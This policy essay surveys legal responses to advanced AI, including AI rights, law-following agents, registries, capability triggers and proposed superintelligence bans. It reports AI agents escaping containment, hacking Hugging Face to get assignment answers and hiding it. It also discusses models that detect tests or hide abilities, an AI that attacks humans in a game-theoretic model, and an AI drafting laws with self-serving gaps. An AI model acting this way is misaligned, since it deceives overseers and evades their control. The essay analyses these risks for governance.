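| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only humans attack (or exploit) | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, the AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

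Salib and Goldstein argue that imposing legal duties on the AI and threatening to punish it would not help. The AI already expects humans to destroy it if they can, so a further penalty would not deter it.

A right not to be shut down works better, but only for some payoffs. In the middle column, the right moves 1,500 units from humans to the AI. The AI now gets more by obeying (1,500) than by rebelling (1,000), and humans get more by exploiting it (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). Such a right can keep the peace only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000, because humans have to give up more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI may also doubt the promise, because the right reduces humans' payoff and they would gain by breaking it later.

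Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that would make both sides richer. An AI that could make enforceable contracts might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each deal is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it would get by attacking. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, so that nobody could force it into bad bargains. A treaty in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack.

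They would refuse AIs several other rights, including rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, because these could suddenly make an AI much stronger.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In another study, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these cases involved only humans, who could not copy themselves or become several times more capable within a year.

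### Whether trade would keep the peace

Trade is the better choice only if each side trusts the other enough. Salib and Goldstein write that trade makes cooperation the dominant strategy, but in the table's last column, an AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. This is still a big improvement on a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust makes no difference.

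Their model also leaves out the possibility that trade will end. They say in a footnote that allowing for this would generally just mean more deals were needed. But suppose the AI makes one deal a day and the arrangement has a fixed chance of collapsing each day. The expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06% a day, or about 20% a year. If the risk is any higher, the AI expects to gain more by attacking, however long trade could in principle last. More valuable or more frequent deals would make trade more attractive, as would a constitution that made the AI's rights hard to repeal.

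Trade also requires humans to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have this even when AI is better at every job. For example, an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers might need its servers repaired. Doing the repair itself would take computing time worth $100 to it, while a human technician would charge $40. It would hire the technician, even though it would do the repair better.

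But this works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. Humans are useful to an AI that is short of computer chips, but they compete for power with one that is short of energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do best to seize the supply and let humans starve. Chips take energy to make and run, so an AI that was first short of chips might end up short of energy.

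The most obvious objection is that rights would help a misaligned AI gain wealth and power. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could fine it for buying weapons, running influence campaigns or improving itself. That reply is fair while courts are stronger than the AI. But companies use their wealth to shape the rules that bind them, as Kulveit and colleagues warned, and a rich AI could do the same without having a vote.

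The proposal therefore suits only the period when an AI is strong enough to resist being switched off but still needs people. Granting the rights earlier would strengthen a system that legislators could still control, and if they waited too long, the AI might no longer need to trade. Legislators would have to recognise that period while they were in it, which is likely to be as hard as recognising superintelligence.

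### Training the AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and having developers design the agents to comply. Such an agent would work loyally for its user but refuse to break the law. The duties would cover core parts of constitutional and criminal law and apply at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

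"Law-Following AI" warns particularly about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever is in charge. An official who wants to imprison opponents illegally needs police officers to make the arrests, and some of them may refuse. AI agents that followed orders would remove that obstacle.

A law-following AI obeys because of its training, so Salib and Goldstein's objection to duties, that threats cannot deter an AI that already expects deletion, does not apply to it. The proposal does depend on developers being able to train an agent that reliably obeys, which is a large part of the alignment problem. An agent might behave lawfully in tests but not in use. Fines on an A-corp could be a backup, because they work even on an agent that doesn't care about the law for its own sake.

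The hospital or company that runs an agent is already bound by law, but a duty on the agent itself could apply where no human has a guilty mind. In the earlier example of an agent that breaks into a competitor's database while preparing a market report, the user may have committed no crime. If the agent itself had a duty not to break in, a court could find a breach and order the company to stop using the agent. The competitor would still need another rule to get compensation.

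### Vague laws, and laws that AI helps to write

Scholars' earlier idea of having programmers translate statutes into code works for a speed limit but not for a duty to take reasonable care. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read laws in ordinary language, as lawyers do, though lawyers often disagree about what a law requires.

An agent that is unsure whether an action is legal could refuse to act, predict what a court would decide, or ask a human. If it always refuses, it will turn down many lawful requests. Asking a human is safer but takes time. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and finds 2% of them legally doubtful. Reviewing those 200 cases at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, so the company would need seven lawyers to keep up with one agent.

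Most agents will therefore have to predict how a court would rule. Human professionals do this too, but they reach different conclusions, and judges settle some of their disagreements. If a million copies of one model all interpreted a tenancy law in the landlord's favour, tenants across a country could lose a protection before any judge had considered the question. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing official answers to common questions and requiring agents to follow them.

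The problem gets worse if AI also helps to write the law, as it has already begun to do. Obeying the law constrains an agent only if someone else decides what the law says. A model that drafts a statute and later applies it could leave an exception that suits its own goals. More likely, it would write a clause that seems clear to it and its copies but that human legislators understand differently. The agents would then follow the law as they read it and produce results that nobody had chosen.

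Legislators could use a different company's model to look for such gaps, and could write the most important prohibitions themselves. They could also require agents to interpret the law as human legislators did when they debated the bill, but this would help only if the legislators had debated the point.

### Tying every agent to a person

The most modest proposal keeps agents as legal objects and ensures that a person answers for each one. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a system for this called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They observe that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to give the permission.

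Under the proposed system, an independent registry would link each agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also carry a digital legal document, cryptographically tied to it, that sets out what it may do. Software would check the agent's actions against this document as it worked, taking account of the law then in force. The design includes a way to revoke an agent's authority.

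In the counterfeit medicines example, the hospital's document might allow purchases of up to $10,000 from licensed suppliers. The software could easily block an order from a supplier without a licence. A rule that the hospital must choose suppliers with reasonable care would be harder for it to enforce, because somebody has to interpret "reasonable care".

Registration would help most when agents from several organisations work together, as in the story of the slow internet connection. It would help less where the responsible party is already known, as in the missed-bleed case, where there is no doubt which hospital used the AI. Blycha and colleagues also describe a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. It accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.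 A registry could not settle that dispute, because it is about how careful the company was.

Criminals won't register their agents, so registration works only if banks, shops and other companies turn unregistered agents away, much as banks refuse customers who won't identify themselves. If only some companies do this, unregistered agents will deal with the rest. Even so, registration is the easiest of the three proposals to defend. It doesn't require anyone to decide what an AI is, and the other two proposals, making AIs liable and making them follow the law, would probably need it too.

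### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and parts of nature, so they are at least partly a response to campaigns to make rivers and lakes legal persons, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River in 2017. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 focused on AI and proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

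A ban on personhood would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal, but probably not registration, which treats the agent as an object. Its effect on A-corps is less certain, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company, and the AI only runs it. Arbel and colleagues cite scholars who think American company law may already allow software to control a company. One of their opponents, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban such companies, arguing they would mostly be useful for crime. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would come closer to doing that than Idaho's law does.

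On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

Whether personhood would obscure responsibility depends on whether the AI's liability replaces human liability or adds to it. Suppose a company makes deliveries with a robot owned by an A-corp that has $50,000, and the robot injures a pedestrian, who wins $1m in damages. If only the A-corp is liable, the pedestrian cannot collect $950,000 of the award, and the company has saved that much by giving its robot a separate legal existence. If the company has to pay whatever the A-corp cannot, the pedestrian receives the full $1m.

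Arbel and colleagues would by default give A-corp owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the new form, though they are willing to remove the limit if it works badly. They point out that courts can already make owners pay if they gave a company too little money or used it to hide fraud, and that people remain liable for their own carelessness. But to rely on these exceptions, injured people would have to argue about the owner's conduct, the kind of lawsuit that making the AI liable was supposed to avoid. It would be safer to start with full liability for owners and relax it only if insurers and courts find that A-corps pay for the harm they cause.

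## Laws written to change as AI grows more capable

Legislators can build changes into a law from the beginning, so that a company's duties, or even who is responsible for a decision, depend on how capable or how safe the AI turns out to be. For example, a law could start with full liability for an AI's owners and relax it only once the evidence allows. A condition that changes the rule in this way is called a *capability trigger*.

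### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find new technologies hard to regulate. Governments can easily change how a technology develops while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU's AI Act shows the risk of legislating early. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mostly by their use, such as hiring or lending. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later and had no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act. Legislators have since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

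A late law can fail because some steps are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and a ban passed a month later won't remove those copies. Other steps, such as letting a profession's skills lapse, take many years to reverse.

A trigger lets legislators pass a law early and leave some decisions for later. But they still have to choose a measurable proxy for the danger or ability they care about. The arrival of superintelligence would not work as a trigger, since people may disagree about when it has happened. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warn in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) that a proxy can stop matching the law's purpose even while everyone obeys the wording.

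### What a trigger can measure

| What the trigger measures | Who usually decides | How a company could game it | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model | The developer, from its own records | Stop just below the limit, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Within a few years, as developers get more out of the same compute |
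| Test results | The developer or an outside tester | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to hide the ability | Often within a year or two, as models outgrow the test |
| Safety record in real use | A regulator, using the operator's reports | Pick easy cases, or report few incidents | With every major update, because the record belongs to the old version |
| An official's finding | A minister or an agency | Lobby, or withhold information | Slowly, but the finding may come late or never |

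A compute threshold lets a law apply before a dangerous ability exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. The weakness is that compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, which is what the law is meant to regulate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, an ability that took 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in January 2026 will take an eighth as many in January 2028. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

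Tests measure ability more directly, but they are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail because the tester didn't try hard enough, and a company that faces expensive duties once its model passes has a reason not to try hard. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

A safety record is the most convincing evidence for ordinary decisions, such as reading scans or driving, where an AI handles many similar cases and each mistake does limited harm. It is useless for ruling out a disaster that only has to happen once. An official can weigh all of this evidence together, but may be slow, badly informed or under political pressure.

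Legislators can combine these measures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category or change the threshold. Officials then use compute only to decide which models to look at first, which is probably the best use for it.

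### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500m have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

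SB 53 uses two triggers. The state sets a compute figure, while each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. A developer could set its thresholds very high and still comply, as long as it published and followed its framework. The penalty is at most $1m per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest rules.

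From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The figure stays at 10^26 unless the legislature changes it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the act that December. The law now resembles California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, a new office in the state's financial regulator, and fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

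Neither law lets officials stop a model or changes who pays for harm. Both mainly give the states information, which they would need for any stricter trigger.

A newer Californian proposal would regulate development itself. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI. The emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, so the legislature would not have to act whenever they became outdated. But a cap on the share alone would not limit the total, so a lab that tripled its computing power under an unchanged cap could also triple the amount it used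 for self-improvement.

### Moving responsibility from the driver to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible once a machine has proved itself. It does this in three steps.

The first is a safety test: the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in immediately. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver.

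Every authorised car must also have a company responsible for making sure it continues to pass the test. This company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it needs a good reputation and enough money. The regulator can fine the company, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

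While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is immune from prosecution for speeding, dangerous driving and other offences that arise from how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and have insurance. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they are legally responsible like any other driver. Some cars will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee those journeys.

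A separate law from 2018 governs compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

This arrangement avoids much of the moral crumple zone, because the law transfers blame to the company when the company takes control. It would not have helped the safety driver in the Uber crash, whose job was to monitor the road. A car that needs monitoring does not pass the British test, so people who supervise unfinished systems can still be prosecuted.

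The weakest point is the handover, because a user-in-charge who has been watching a film for an hour may need time to understand the traffic around the car. The Act sensibly requires the warning to give the person enough time, and the car to cope safely if nobody responds. The regulator will have to test whether a particular car gives enough time, using real, distracted people.

Most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations that did not exist when Parliament passed the Act in May 2024. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026, and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it was still collecting evidence on how authorisation should work. On that timetable, drivers will not be able to rely on the immunity until more than three years after the Act was passed. Parliament still settled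 who would be responsible before millions of people owned such cars.

### What 500 prescriptions can prove

Utah is trying a quicker version of the same idea in medicine. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, as Becker's reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. Human oversight loosens in stages:

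| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a sample every week |

In terms of delegation, the AI advises in the first stage and acts alone in the other two. How much should a perfect start reassure anyone? If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening:

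p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases without an error | The true error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 perfect prescriptions, the AI's rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 33. After 500, it could still be as high as about one in 167. An AI with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make no mistakes in 500 prescriptions about 61% of the time.

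These figures also hold only if the doctor notices every error. If the doctor catches only 30% of errors, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. Some errors, such as one that causes a bad skin reaction, may not show up until weeks after the review.

The weekly sample is better for finding common problems than rare ones. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes one serious error per 1,000, a doctor who checks 50 cases a week will come across an error about once every 20 weeks. By then, errors will have affected about 20 patients.

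That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes are mild and the patient can stop using the cream, but it would not be for blood thinners. The number of supervised cases should depend on how bad an error would be, so a programme for a riskier drug would need more than Utah's 100 and 500 cases.

According to Becker, the stages also depend on how many patients the AI has treated. It would be safer to make each stage depend on the errors found in the previous one, and to restart the count when the company replaces the model.

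Fatal crashes are so rare that Britain's regulator can learn little from them about the safety of driverless cars before it authorises them. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million miles driven on British roads. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that. This is more than twice as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The regulator will have to rely at first on simulations, track tests and data on less serious crashes, and keep monitoring the cars after it authorises them.

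### Bills that would stop the transition

The British and Utah schemes assume that handing decisions to a good enough AI is desirable. Three bills from September 2026 instead address the risk that developers may build an AI nobody can control.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would permanently ban both. It would also pause work on any AI trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need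 a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside every leading lab. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

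Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill comes from the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI, which drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill's definition of superintelligence depends on whether an AI can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

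| | Sanders and Casar | Khanna | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Superintelligence, by either definition | Self-improving AI | AI that can defeat human authorities |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | Large fines or imprisonment |
| When it ends | The ban never does; the pause ends when the department has staff and rules | When federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity | No end reported |
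| Position in late 2026 | Introduced, with long odds | Summary released in September, before the text | Introduced, but the government opposes it |

None of the three is likely to pass soon. The Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In Britain, bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, and that its second reading was due on 13 November. The bill probably wasn't debated that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the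 subject in the Commons chamber.

### The case for a ban, and its difficulties

Supporters of a ban argue that people should learn how to control superintelligent AI before building it, because nobody could repair the damage if they did it the other way around. Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep such AI under human control. AI systems well short of superintelligence have already provided some evidence for this worry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they had done.

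A ban would also bind every lab in the country, so none would fall behind domestic rivals by stopping. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, perhaps partly for this reason. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

The main difficulty is defining what the ban covers. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models do breakthrough work in mathematics and science, so they might already be illegal under that wording. The version with "most domains or tasks" is narrower, but applying it still requires counting the tasks and deciding whether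 to compare the AI with an average person or an expert. Axios notes that on the day the sponsors announced the ban, OpenAI's president said a new model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and a law with 20-year sentences would face that challenge.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Current chatbots can do that, so if the provision bans every system with such a capacity, as Casar's description suggests, it covers much more than superintelligence.

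Sobel's definition is better in that it concerns what people are afraid of, an AI that human authorities can't stop, and doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence. However, whether an AI meets the definition depends partly on the authorities' defences, so the same model might be legal in a country with excellent computer security and illegal in one with poor security. A program that could do nothing but hack might also qualify. Developers may not know whether a model meets the definition until they have built it, which is why the bill would also restrict precursors.

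ControlAI uses a different definition in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would allow the government to shut systems down in an emergency. The amendment refers to AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the list uses "and", a system must be able to do all three to qualify.

Khanna's focus on self-improvement avoids these definitions but raises the problem of formal authority again. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if an engineer approves each change after a quick glance, it is unclear whether the AI is improving itself. A lab could have someone click "approve" and say that a human made every decision. The agency would need auditors who could tell how much the engineer contributed, so placing auditors inside the labs may be the most useful part of the bill.

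Opponents also object that a national pause would let other countries take the lead. In September, President Trump described AI as a race, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. All three bills call for such agreements, but only Khanna's summary mentions export controls to pressure countries that refuse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that takes the danger seriously, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach".

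Even a successful ban would not affect most of the transition. An AI that reads brain scans or decides a million loan applications is not superintelligent under any of these definitions and does not need to improve itself. People could therefore lose effective authority over medicine and credit even if everyone obeyed the ban.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, opposes Sobel's bill but shares some of the concerns behind it. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents,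 independent checks and beneficial use.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. The government has not ruled out acting domestically. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is exploring narrower measures on national security. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

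The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, but one reluctant member can weaken any agreement. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so an agreement with penalties looks unlikely while he is president. Shared incident reporting is a more realistic goal, because a government can want to hear about other countries' accidents without wanting to limit its own companies.

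The compact would also need to define its central promise of keeping control. If that only means that a human signs, governments could meet the promise without changing anything. The promise would be more useful if governments agreed to publish how much time reviewers have, how often they overrule the AI and how often they are right to do so.

### Building the capacity to decide later

Governments could also postpone most of the substantive decisions and prepare to make them well. The Institute for Law and AI has argued for building up the state's capacity now, by hiring people who can test models, requiring developers to share information and protecting employees who report dangers. Governments could then respond to AI as it develops, without having to guess today whether they will need a ban, a licence, or little or no regulation.

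The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill from 2025, would allow oversight to change as AI grows more capable. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying with it. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it at least once a year. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the plan's options could include nationalisation if superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

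Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, has called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) is mostly about present harms, but a regulator set up to deal with those would already have staff and data when something more serious happened.

Preparation is useful under almost any view of AI, so it is easier to support than a ban. Its weakness is that it depends on governments still being able to act later, when the best experts may work for the labs at salaries no ministry can match. A capable agency with no legal powers could also see a disaster coming and have to wait for Congress to act. Giving the agency emergency powers in advance would solve that problem, but a government could misuse them, so they should be narrow and expire after a few weeks unless legislators renew them.

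Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn offer a way to compare such proposals in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They don't recommend a particular law. Because people disagree about what an ideal policy would be, they list directions in which the prospect of superintelligence should push policy, whatever someone's starting point. Among other things, they want:

- rapid progress in AI together with more work on safety, and ways to prevent disastrous failures of global coordination
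- benefits for everyone, with enough continuity that people's existing claims and institutions don't suddenly lose their value
- protection for digital minds that might be able to suffer
- decision-makers who understand the technology, can act quickly and can adapt

These goals conflict. A permanent ban takes safety very seriously but gives up much of the progress and is hard to adapt. Capacity-building does well on understanding and adaptability, but it produces quick decisions only if someone already has the power to make them. The goals are deliberately listed without weights, but comparing a proposal against them shows what its supporters may have left out.

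### Defaults, expiry, reversal and certification

Whatever a law's trigger measures, its drafters have to decide what happens if nobody acts. Sanders and Casar's pause would continue until the new department had staff and rules. A president who disliked AI could keep the pause going by never filling the posts, and one who liked AI could end it within weeks by appointing friendly staff. Sanders's earlier bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would similarly halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. In California, inaction loosens the law, because an outdated compute threshold lets increasingly capable models escape it. A loose default does little harm for acne creams, but a strict one makes sense if a mistake could be irreversible, because those who want to go ahead then have to produce the evidence.

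Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. The Risk Evaluation Act's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is reasonable for an agency but far too long for a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 1,400 in seven years, and the Act's 10^26 threshold will be almost meaningless long before then. A law could give the agency seven years but make the threshold lapse after one or two unless an official confirms or replaces it. The drafters would also need to say what applies if the threshold lapses, because otherwise companies could escape the law by delaying the official's decision.

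Reversal requires both the legal power to switch the AI off and people who can take over its work. Britain can withdraw a self-driving car's authorisation because most owners will, for now, still know how to drive. A hospital that has let its last radiologist go would have nobody to read its scans if it switched off the AI. Lawmakers could therefore require deployers in critical fields to keep a minimum number of trained staff, and to prove that those staff can cope by working without the AI for a day every few months. Hospital staff would miss more bleeds on those days, so a hospital might have them practise on old scans instead.

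Someone has to declare that the AI has reached the trigger or passed the test, so the choice of certifier affects all the other choices in the law. Developers know their systems best but gain from a favourable answer. Outside auditors depend on developers for future work if developers choose and pay them. An agency could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and charging developers a fee. Ministers answer to voters but may also want to attract an industry. In Britain, the transport secretary will authorise self-driving cars while the government promotes them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly makes up for this by creating independent inspectors, who investigate the causes of crashes and leave others to assign blame.
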